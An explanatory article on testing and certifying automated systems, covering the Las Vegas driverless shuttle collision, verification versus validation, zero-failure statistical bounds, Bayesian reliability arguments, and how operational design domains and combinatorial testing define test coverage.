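# Broad Testing and Multiple Metrics in the Safety Assurance of Automated Systems

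## What testing, metrics and certification mean for automated systems

An automated system makes or carries out decisions with little or no human action at the time. Examples include driverless cars, diagnostic models that identify tumours on scans, and AI agents that book travel and edit files for a user. Assurance is the work of establishing justified confidence, before people rely on such a system, that it is safe enough for its intended use. Much of the evidence comes from testing, which involves running the system, measuring what it does, and comparing the measurements with what people need from it. Many engineers, regulators and researchers believe that tests should cover the conditions the system will operate in, and that the result should depend on several measures, because a serious fault may not show up in a single overall score.

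### The requirement in the 2022 Blueprint

The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, released on 4 October 2022 (Akin Gump, *White House Reveals Long-Anticipated 'AI Bill of Rights'*, 2022), asks for "extensive testing before deployment". Testers should reproduce the conditions of real use as closely as they can, and may have to test again for each deployment where conditions differ in ways that matter. They should account for the people around the system as well as the technology, since an operator or reviewer can change the outcome. They should then compare the results with the existing procedure, which is often a human one. The system has to perform at least as well as humans before launch and for as long as it is in use. Testing may lead to a decision not to deploy.

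That last provision matters because a test doesn't protect anyone if the developer will launch regardless of the results, though the developer may still learn something useful from it.

The White House illustrated the harm it had in mind with a proprietary model that hundreds of hospitals had adopted to predict which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent study found that the model performed worse than its designer had claimed, and that its false alarms caused "alert fatigue", in which staff stop paying attention to warnings. A hospital that measured only the share of sepsis cases the model caught could have missed the problem with false alarms.

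The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *About this Document* described the Blueprint as non-binding and not a statement of US government policy, and the site that hosts it is now an archive, "frozen in time". The human baseline does appear in binding law, though. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets rules for approving driverless vehicles, defines an "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Because the situations must be comparable, a slow shuttle on city streets has to match human drivers on slow city streets, not an average that includes motorways.

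### A driverless shuttle in Las Vegas

The vocabulary of testing is easier to learn from a real vehicle. On 8 November 2017, a driverless shuttle began carrying the public around a 0.6-mile loop in downtown Las Vegas and collided with a truck the same day. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes the sequence of events in *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada*.

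Navya, a French company, had built the shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals. Keolis, a transport operator, ran it with an attendant on board. A delivery truck was reversing into an alley ahead of the shuttle. The shuttle's sensors detected the truck at 45 metres, and it began to slow at 30 metres. It stopped about 3 metres short of the truck, the gap Navya had programmed it to leave before any obstacle. The passengers and the attendant waved at the driver, but the truck kept moving, and its front tyre struck the shuttle's bodywork eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped. The damage was minor and nobody was hurt. Consumer Reports quoted a statement from the city that the "shuttle did what it was supposed to do".

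Engineers distinguish between verification and validation, and whether the city was right depends on that distinction. NASA defines verification as proof that a product complies with its requirements, which are "shall" statements that engineers can check by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Validation is proof that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. NASA also expresses the two as questions: "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?"

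Suppose one of the shuttle's requirements was to stop 3 metres from an obstacle in its path. It did well on that requirement, though less clearly than the city's statement implies. The attendant pressed an emergency stop button when the shuttle was 3.1 metres from the truck and moving at less than 1 mph, so the event does not quite prove that the automation would have kept that distance on its own.

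Validation concerns whether the shuttle served its purpose, which was to carry passengers safely through live traffic, including around truck drivers who expect other vehicles to make room. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's reversing, together with his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away for him to finish. It also found that the attendant's inability to take manual control quickly contributed to the collision. The hand-held controller, which could have sounded the horn, was in a storage space at one end of the cabin. Keolis later told attendants to keep it within reach. The NTSB did not describe the case in terms of verification and validation, and one scrape caused by a truck driver is not evidence that the shuttle was dangerous. But the case shows how a vehicle can meet a written requirement while the service around it falls short of what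 passengers need.

A metric is a defined quantity that testers compute from a system's behaviour, such as the gap the shuttle leaves when it stops, or its collisions per thousand hours. A threshold is the value the metric must reach for the result to be acceptable. Testers have to set it before the test, because afterwards they could always choose one that fits the results. NASA lists acceptance criteria for each requirement as something that should exist before verification begins. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2020), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, used the word similarly when it described the federal standards as a "threshold of performance" that a vehicle must at least attain. Engineers also use "threshold" for a value that triggers an action but doesn't determine whether the system is safe. For example, a camera on the shuttle's windshield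 saved a recording whenever the vehicle lost more than about 9 mph of speed in one second.

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. The European Commission includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions in it, along with road and traffic features. Each restriction reduces the range of conditions that testing has to cover. The Las Vegas shuttle had a narrow ODD. It could drive itself only on a loop that its operators had fully mapped and had planned with only right turns, and it was limited to 25 kilometres per hour. Nevada's licence excluded fog, snow, ice, highways, residential areas and unpaved roads, but allowed rain and darkness.

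It does not remove other people, so testers also work with scenarios, which are sequences of events whose details they can vary. For example, a truck reverses toward the shuttle at a given speed and angle, with or without a car close behind. The truck driver in Las Vegas worked his route two or three times a week and told investigators that backing into the alley was normal procedure. Police cited him for it because the alley was one-way and for exits only. A scenario list based on the traffic code would have left out this maneuver, even though it happened on that street every week.

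### Certificates and who issues them

Testing is one step towards certification. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, describes the whole procedure, which is called conformity assessment. Someone examines a product against specified requirements and gathers evidence, which may include a test report. Someone then decides whether the evidence demonstrates that the product meets the requirements. If it does, someone issues a formal statement to that effect, called an attestation, and later surveillance may check that the statement remains true. When the evidence concerns safety, the maker may organise it into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

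Certification, in the broad sense, is a formal statement that a system meets specified requirements. Its three forms differ in who makes the statement.

Under type approval, a public authority must approve a type of product before anyone may sell it. The European Union handles vehicles this way, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*. An independent body may instead assess the product and certify it. The International Organization for Standardization's *Conformity assessment* defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. Under self-certification, the maker itself states that the product meets the requirements and can sell it without asking an authority first.

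American vehicle makers self-certify. NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2016) argues that this avoids the cost and delay of the government-mandated testing required for type approval, and so brings safety technology to market sooner. NHTSA checks compliance afterwards, through a testing programme it has run since 1968. But a company with a product to sell is judging its own evidence, and an error may come to light only once the vehicles are on the road. How much that matters depends partly on how much room the requirement leaves for interpretation, which is little when a standard prescribes a crash test and a numerical threshold, but far more when the claim is that a vehicle drives safely in a city.

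The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000, quoted in Gaia-X's *Certification*, defines certification as attestation by a third party. A maker's own statement is a "declaration". American law uses the term "self-certification", which causes some confusion because it nearly contradicts these definitions. The standard also includes a caution, reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, that a statement of conformity provides no legal guarantee by itself.

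The Las Vegas shuttle carried passengers under permits, without a certificate of any of these kinds. It had no steering wheel or pedals and could not meet all the federal standards, so Keolis imported it under a provision for research and demonstrations. NHTSA required a label warning passengers that the shuttle did not comply, and required Keolis to report crashes and near misses within 24 hours. Keolis affirmed on Nevada's application form that the vehicle was safe, and the state issued a testing licence five days after Keolis applied.

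A reader of a certificate also needs to know what it covers. Carnahan and Phelps use the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element will not provide confidence in the pot's electrical safety. Similarly, a certificate will not provide confidence in an automated system's safety if the underlying standard covers braking and lighting but not the software that determines when to brake.

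A certifier can examine either a particular vehicle design or the processes of the organisation that made it, including how its engineers look for hazards, who has the authority to halt a release and how it investigates incidents. Certifying a design gives direct evidence about one version. Process certification covers every version the organisation produces, including future ones, but the evidence is indirect, and a well-run organisation can still build a bad product. Regulators of driverless vehicles have lately moved toward certifying processes. According to a United Nations session record on the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts of the first global rules rely more on the maker's safety management system, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The UN forum adopted the rules in June 2026, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road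 for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### Why learned systems strain ordinary testing

The move toward process has a technical cause. The shuttle's three-metre gap is an easy requirement to write down, program and check with a tape measure. Systems that learn from data mostly do things for which nobody can write such a rule. No engineer can state, in terms of pixels, what every pedestrian looks like, so developers collect examples, label them, and train a model to reproduce the labels. The examples stand in for a specification. A high score on further examples of the same sort shows that the model agrees with the labels, but not that the labels cover what matters. In one of the White House's cases, for example, a social media platform's automated moderation silenced Black users who had quoted racist messages to criticise them. The difference between an insult and a quotation of it is easy to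 explain to a person but very hard to turn into a "shall" statement that a tester could verify.

When a system's behaviour comes from data, it can behave in ways that no one chose. The White House described a policing algorithm that kept sending officers to neighbourhoods they already visited regularly, even where crime was not highest, because records of earlier arrests and the algorithm's own predictions fed back into it. Reviewers could have checked every line of the software without finding an error.

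Testing at the extremes also reveals less about a learned model than about physical equipment. NASA qualifies a flight design by testing it at the extremes of its expected environment, to show that it will operate with the intended margins. If a valve works at the hottest and coldest temperatures it will meet, it will probably work in between. But a learned model may recognise a cyclist in bright sun and in darkness and miss one at dusk, or respond differently to two images that look the same to a person. Testers therefore have to sample many more of the conditions it could meet.

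Outside controlled settings, the range of situations an automated system may face is open-ended. A caged factory robot is exposed only to what its owners put in the cage, whereas a vehicle on a public street has to handle whatever turns up, and a hospital model is used with patients and record-keeping habits that may differ from those behind its training data. This difference between the conditions of development and use is called distribution shift, which is why the White House wanted new testing where deployments differ.

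NASA verifies a design once, however many units it builds, "as long as the design doesn't change", but developers of learned systems change their designs all the time. The White House expected them to retrain models as conditions shifted and to keep a way of reverting to an earlier working version. NHTSA also assumed there would be changes when it asked Keolis to report difficult cases that the shuttle "could not handle without further modification". Strictly speaking, test results from before a retraining describe only the earlier version. Some of that evidence surely carries over, since the new version usually resembles the old one, but retraining to fix one fault can introduce another, so a developer who wants to reuse old results has to argue that they still apply.

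To decide whether to trust an automated system, people must settle how much testing is enough, under which conditions it should take place, and which measures should be used to judge the results. Keolis tested the Las Vegas shuttle for three weeks before opening it to the public, and over the year-long pilot it ran for 1,515 hours and carried 32,827 riders. Whether these figures are sufficient depends on how rare a failure they are supposed to rule out. The hours also provide little assurance if they never included situations such as an encounter with a reversing truck. The shuttle's collision would count as a success if measured by the gap the shuttle left but as a failure if measured by the number of collisions, and neither measure would have revealed that the horn was in a cupboard.

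## How much testing a claimed failure rate requires

The longer a test runs without a failure, the lower the failure rate it can support. If the Las Vegas shuttle had completed its 1,515 hours without a collision, the test would have supported a claim of fewer than one collision in about 500 hours. It could not have supported a claim of one in 10,000 hours, even if that had been the true rate.

### The zero-failure bound

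Suppose failures arrive at a constant rate r per unit of exposure, where a unit may be a mile, an hour or a task, and that what happens in one unit doesn't affect the others. The chance of completing n units without a failure is (1 − r)^n, which for small r is very close to e^(−rn). To claim a rate below r with confidence C, testers need a run so long that a system failing at rate r would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

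n = −ln(1 − C) / r

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so testers need about 3/r units. Equally, n clean units put an upper limit of about 3/n on the rate, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The rule is routine in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and says regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that no trial participant had. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients on the drug. If none of them had liver problems, the investigators could have been 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in such a population, so they added comparison groups.

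"95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a test this long would finish without a failure at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the system meets the limit, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

The amount of testing required grows quickly as the claimed failure rate falls. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to support a claim that it does no worse. Aviation authorities ask that some critical aircraft systems fail no more than once in a billion hours. Supporting that claim would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single copy. An AI agent that completes 300 tasks without a failure may still have a failure rate of 1%, which would mean about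 10,000 failures in a million tasks.

A system whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass this test only one time in twenty, and one with a tenth of that rate would still fail about a quarter of the time. A developer who wants a good chance of passing therefore needs either a system with a failure rate far below the claimed one or a longer test that allows some failures.

Clean test records are also a poor way to rank systems when failures are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers 520 prompts designed to make an AI model produce harmful output. A model that does so once in 1,000 prompts is 0.77 times as likely to get through all 520 cleanly as one that does so once in 2,000, so a clean result barely helps to tell them apart. Kaur defends such tests for more common harms, however. If the two rates are one in 100 and one in 200,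 the safer model is nearly 14 times as likely to get through cleanly. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains that when a model shows no rare failures before or after extra safety training, its developers have only two upper limits on the failure rate and can't tell whether the training helped.

### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to support three kinds of claim. They converted miles into years by assuming a fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. All the figures below are for 95% confidence, and those in the last row also give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

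| Claim about the driverless fleet | Miles needed for deaths (human rate: 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Miles needed for reported injuries (human rate: 77) | Miles needed for reported crashes (human rate: 190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is at most the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Its rate, if close to the human rate, is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
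| Its rate is 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The first row assumes a perfect record, which no large fleet will keep for long. Once failures occur, the precision of the estimated rate depends on the number of failures. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 failures, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for a 95% interval. At the death rate for human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to accumulate 96 deaths.

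The mileage in the third row is larger because the test has to separate two similar rates. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would on average be involved in about 124 deaths, and vehicles 20% safer in about 99. Chance alone typically moves a count of 99 up or down by about 10, its square root. The gap of 25 deaths is just wide enough for a test with these error rates. If the vehicles were only 5% safer, the gap would be smaller and the test would require 215 billion miles.

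Kalra and Paddock considered even these figures optimistic, because they treated the human rate as known and fixed. The fatality rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and crashes go unreported. Excluding motorcyclists, who die at a rate of about 23 per 100 million miles, would lower the human benchmark and raise the mileage needed to show that a system matches it.

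They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. The years in the table depend heavily on the assumed fleet size, though. By the same arithmetic, 2,500 vehicles would cover 275 million miles in about six months. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015, and Waymo's had passed 20 million by 2020. But a company running thousands of vehicles around the clock has in most respects already deployed them, so most evidence about deaths will come too late to inform the decision to deploy.

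Peter Bishop, chief scientist at the safety consultancy Adelard, objected that deaths might be the wrong thing to count. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, posted to an engineers' mailing list, Bishop (2016) pointed out that seat belts and air bags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them. Crashes are common enough to measure, and he estimated from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each in a year. RAND's table gives 1.6 million, but the difference doesn't affect his point. Kalra and Paddock themselves thought crash rates were the one measure that test driving might settle.

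The saving depends on automated vehicles' crashes being about as deadly, on average, as those of human drivers. A car that avoided most parking scrapes but occasionally failed to brake at high speed could have a low crash rate and a high death rate. Thomas (2016) replied to Bishop in the same discussion that the miles would have to come from the same range and frequency of conditions as the human miles. This is hard to achieve because the national crash rate includes snow, night driving and bad junctions. A year of driving on dry suburban roads would not be comparable, however many miles the cars covered.

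### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced the same difficulty in a more extreme form. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that a critical system fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. The size of a fleet makes this requirement less excessive than it looks. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, that rate still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

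In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and these systems are so expensive that a test can rarely include more than ten copies.

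Engineers had hoped to avoid such waits by measuring how much a program's failure rate fell with each early bug fix and extrapolating to the final version. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take more than 300,000 years.

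Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a real command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so those that remain tend to cause failures only rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. If a repair introduces a new fault, nobody can put a limit on how bad it might be without testing again.

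Another hope was redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system acts on the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. That figure is so low mainly because it assumes independence, which experiments have contradicted. Butler and Finelli describe one by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being harder than others, so that when one programmer mishandles an input, the next is more likely to mishandle it too.

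Testing can't easily justify the assumption of independence either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini also described the problem in terms of prediction. If an observer has no prior knowledge of a system and has watched it run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has an even chance of running for as long again, so an even chance of a billion more hours without failure requires a billion such hours already observed. They argued that better statistics could not make up for the missing evidence.

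One response is to claim less reliability for the software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to rely on separate safety mechanisms for any further reliability. About 30,000 test demands without a failure would support that figure at 95% confidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, but also says that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

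In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that the limit on what anyone can show depends on the system and the available evidence. They denied having proposed the fixed numerical ceiling that readers have sometimes attributed to their 1993 argument. They also disagreed with people who used the argument to defend certification without a numerical demonstration. In their view, if the evidence supports only limited confidence, accepting the system is a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and people should make it openly.

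### What prior evidence adds

Engineers usually know something about a system before testing it, because they have analysed the design, run simulations and seen how similar systems performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results. An assessor begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and uses the test results to update it into a posterior. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior. When a test produces few failures or none, details of the prior that the assessor chose for mathematical convenience can determine the conclusion.

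Conservative Bayesian inference requires an assessor to specify only the parts of the prior they can defend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) applies it to driverless cars. The assessor states a confidence θ that the vehicle meets an engineering goal, a death rate of at most ε per mile. The assessor also gives a lower limit on the death rate for any vehicle, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim under assessment.

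For a claim that the death rate is below p, where p is less strict than the goal ε, the worst case after a clean test is simple. If the vehicle meets its goal, it only just does so, and if it doesn't, it only just misses the claim. A vehicle that barely misses is the hardest kind to expose by testing. After n miles without a death, the odds in favour of the claim are

θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε at a hundredth of that. Confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts out 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1, so the driving has to multiply them by only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts out 10% confident has odds of 1 to 9, so the driving has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles. The classical calculation, which uses no prior, gives 275 million miles.

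So most of the reduction in required testing comes from what the assessor believed before the road test. Justifying 90% confidence that a new vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers takes strong evidence, and a developer's record with earlier products is unlikely to be enough. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and nothing else is known, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% would take eight successes out of eight. Demonstrating even one of those successes by the zero-failure bound would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

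Zhao and colleagues expect the confidence to come mainly from design. A car might have a separate system that does little except bring it to a safe stop. If that system is simple and doesn't depend on machine learning, engineers may be able to verify it by conventional means. This seems the most promising route, but the system won't protect anyone if it fails to recognise the danger or if stopping is the wrong response.

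The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however long the clean record, because the assessor expressed no belief about anything better. A strong prior reduces the miles needed when the record is clean, but it helps less after a death. To support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the method needs 3.9 billion miles, even with 90% initial confidence. A standard Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior, which initially treats all rates as equally likely, needs 1.15 billion.

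A more modest approach is to predict only the near future. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer releases vehicles in stages. Safe operation at one stage supports a prediction about a limited period ahead, and that prediction supports a somewhat larger next stage. Short predictions are easier because, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, even an observer with no prior knowledge can assign a 95% probability to the next 50,000 miles being failure-free after a million failure-free miles. People on the road during the early stages still bear the risk while the evidence accumulates.

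### Assumptions that often fail

All these calculations assume that someone would notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, advises readers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for harms when a study reports none. The same question applies to tests of automated systems, particularly when a computer checks the results. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, and that the doubt was now whether the test equipment could reliably recognise a wrong answer.

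The records may also lack necessary detail. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either approves a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. If the log counts failures without recording which kind occurred, an assessor who tries to be cautious may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

The assumption that tests are independent is another weak point. A monitor that misjudges a cyclist in one fraction of a second will probably do so in the next, and Salako and Muhammad call the assumption approximate "at best" for successive decisions of this kind. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) therefore models a system whose chance of failing can change after a failure. A similar problem arises with AI agents when testers build many cases from a few tasks.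 *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, derives its cases from 76 source tasks and groups cases from the same task when calculating uncertainty. If an agent's 300 runs without a failure were 30 tasks repeated ten times, and the agent behaved the same way each time, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 10% instead of 1%.

The exposure also has to represent real use, as Thomas said of the miles. Littlewood and Strigini note that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that in 1993 nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. More testing in unrepresentative conditions therefore only reduces the statistical uncertainty about reliability in those conditions.

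Finally, the system must stay the same during any testing used to support a reliability claim, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires. Developers who update their software every few weeks would never accumulate enough miles under that rule, so Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an older version's record can count as evidence for a new one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles needed to support the human-level claim. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million.

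That last figure is more than twice what the old version needed, even though the new one is probably an improvement. The new version needs more testing because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version met a very strict goal, but has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse. The same figures apply when an unchanged vehicle moves to a new city whose roads the assessor thinks are probably no more dangerous.

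## Defining operating conditions and measuring how well tests cover them

Developers need a written description of a system's operating conditions before they can measure how much of them they have tested. For a vehicle, this description is called the operational design domain (ODD), and ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), or ISO 34503, is a standard for writing one in enough detail to test against. The operating conditions of general-purpose AI models are harder to describe because users can ask for almost anything.

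### From a domain to a test case

The developer first lists attributes under three headings. Scenery is whatever stays in place, such as lanes, junctions and signs. A drawbridge counts as scenery because its location is fixed, even though it opens and closes. Environmental conditions include weather, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

Each attribute then needs a measurable range. Under ISO's rules, a developer who includes an attribute without qualification also includes everything beneath it, so an ODD that allows "rain" also allows cloudbursts. A vehicle that can handle only light rain needs a narrower entry, such as rainfall below 2.5 mm per hour. Ranges can also depend on one another. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

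The next step is to write scenarios. For the Las Vegas shuttle, a tester might write "a truck ahead reverses toward the shuttle and does not stop". This is a functional scenario. An abstract scenario expresses the same events in a formal language that software can read. A logical scenario adds parameters with ranges. For example, the truck might reverse at 1 to 10 km/h from a distance of 5 to 45 metres, with a car 2 to 20 metres behind the shuttle or no car at all. Choosing one value for each parameter gives a concrete scenario, which testers can run on a track or in a simulator.

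The test also needs a rule for what counts as passing. Somebody has to decide in advance whether the shuttle passes if it stops in good time and the truck then hits it. Software testers call this the oracle problem, and it gets worse as the number of tests grows.

ISO asks for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it. A shuttle that was not designed for snow should not start a trip in it, and should reach a safe state if snow begins during a trip.

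A vehicle may also encounter street conditions that its designers left out. ISO calls the conditions where a vehicle actually operates the target operational domain, to distinguish them from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was built for. NIST's related document, the operating envelope specification, describes the driving environment, lists behaviours such as changing lanes and crossing intersections, and gives criteria for judging how well a vehicle performs them. NIST compares the ODD to a vehicle's résumé and the specification to a job description. A city could check a vehicle's ODD against the specification before admitting it.

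### Covering combinations of conditions

If an ODD has ten conditions and testers divide each into five values, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Running them all at one minute each would take more than 18 years.

Combinatorial testing avoids most of this work by assuming that a failure usually depends on only a few conditions at once. Kuhn and Reilly studied failure reports for a web browser and a web server, and found that one or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70% of the failures and that none needed more than six (recounted in Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004). According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, nobody has since found a failure that needs more than six.

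If that holds, testers don't need every combination of all ten conditions. In pairwise testing, they need a set of tests in which every pair of values, such as heavy rain and darkness, appears together at least once. Each test assigns a value to all ten conditions, so it covers 45 pairs. The same idea extends to groups of three or more values.

| What the tests must include | Combinations to cover | Tests needed |
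|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 50 | 5 |
| Every pair of values | 1,125 | At least 29 |
| Every group of three | 15,000 | At most 444 |
| Every group of four | 131,250 | At most 3,019 |
| Every combination of all ten | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

The pairwise figure is a lower bound because *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives 29 as the smallest possible set for seven five-value conditions, and ten conditions cannot need fewer. The figures for groups of three and four come from *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2008), in which Kuhn, Lei and Kacker generated test sets for 20 five-value conditions. These sets also work for ten conditions, because deleting the other ten leaves every remaining group covered. Random selection requires more tests. For ten conditions with four values each, a designed set covered every group of three in 151 tests, while random selection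 needed about 914.

Pairwise testing can easily miss a failure that needs three conditions, such as a reversing truck, low sun and a car close behind. A set of 40 tests covers at most 4,800 of the 15,000 groups of three, less than a third. Kuhn and colleagues measured the effect on 41 versions of a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, in which other researchers had planted realistic faults. Pairwise tests found 53% of the faults, and tests of combinations of up to five conditions found all of them. The full set, which covered combinations of up to six conditions, contained 17,000 tests. It took only minutes to generate and run because Kuhn's team had already written a formal model to supply the correct answers.

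NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes such testing as "effectively exhaustive", but acknowledges that it cannot guarantee finding every defect. The description is harder to justify for learned systems, because the failure data come largely from conventional software, in which programmers write explicit conditions and sometimes get them wrong. A vision model has no such conditions, and may fail at one light level within the "dusk" category while handling the rest correctly. Combinatorial tests can still reveal mixtures of conditions that testers have neglected. NIST has also published ways to measure the share of combinations that an existing test set covers, and a developer could apply them to drives a fleet has already made.

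### Weighting coverage by exposure

A combinatorial test set includes common and rare values with similar frequency. This helps testers find faults, but it makes the pass rate a poor estimate of how often the system will fail in use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates the problem with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, where there are about three dogs for every four cats, the accuracy would be 90.7%.

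Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the ODD. An engineer divides the domain into classes, estimates how often each value occurs, and describes the main dependencies, such as skiers being unlikely in hot weather. Software then calculates the probability of each combination and draws test cases in those proportions. The engineer should keep dividing the classes until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a class. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody can do this systematically for a realistic domain, but reports that even a rough model gave better results than combinatorial selection.

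The probabilities also determine when testing can end. Suppose a developer wants to show that a system fails in fewer than 1% of cases, and its true failure rate is 0.5%. By Wiesbrock's formula, the developer needs about 3,100 representative cases to keep the chance of a wrong verdict in either direction to 5%. The zero-failure bound requires only about 300 cases, but a system with a 0.5% failure rate would usually fail at least one of them.

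A developer who already has unrepresentative results can reweight them. Weighting the second tester's results by the proportions of cats and dogs in Germany recovers the 90.7%. But more than half of that figure then depends on only 100 cat images, so its margin of error is about 50% larger than that of a representative sample of the same size.

Weighting tests by exposure leaves very few tests for rare but dangerous conditions. If a child runs into the road on one drive in 10,000, a representative sample of 3,100 drives will probably contain no such child. An average can also hide poor performance for one group. Wiesbrock describes a detector that must miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, its overall miss rate is almost exactly the permitted limit. Testers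 therefore need separate requirements for such groups, and targeted tests for rare dangers alongside the representative sample.

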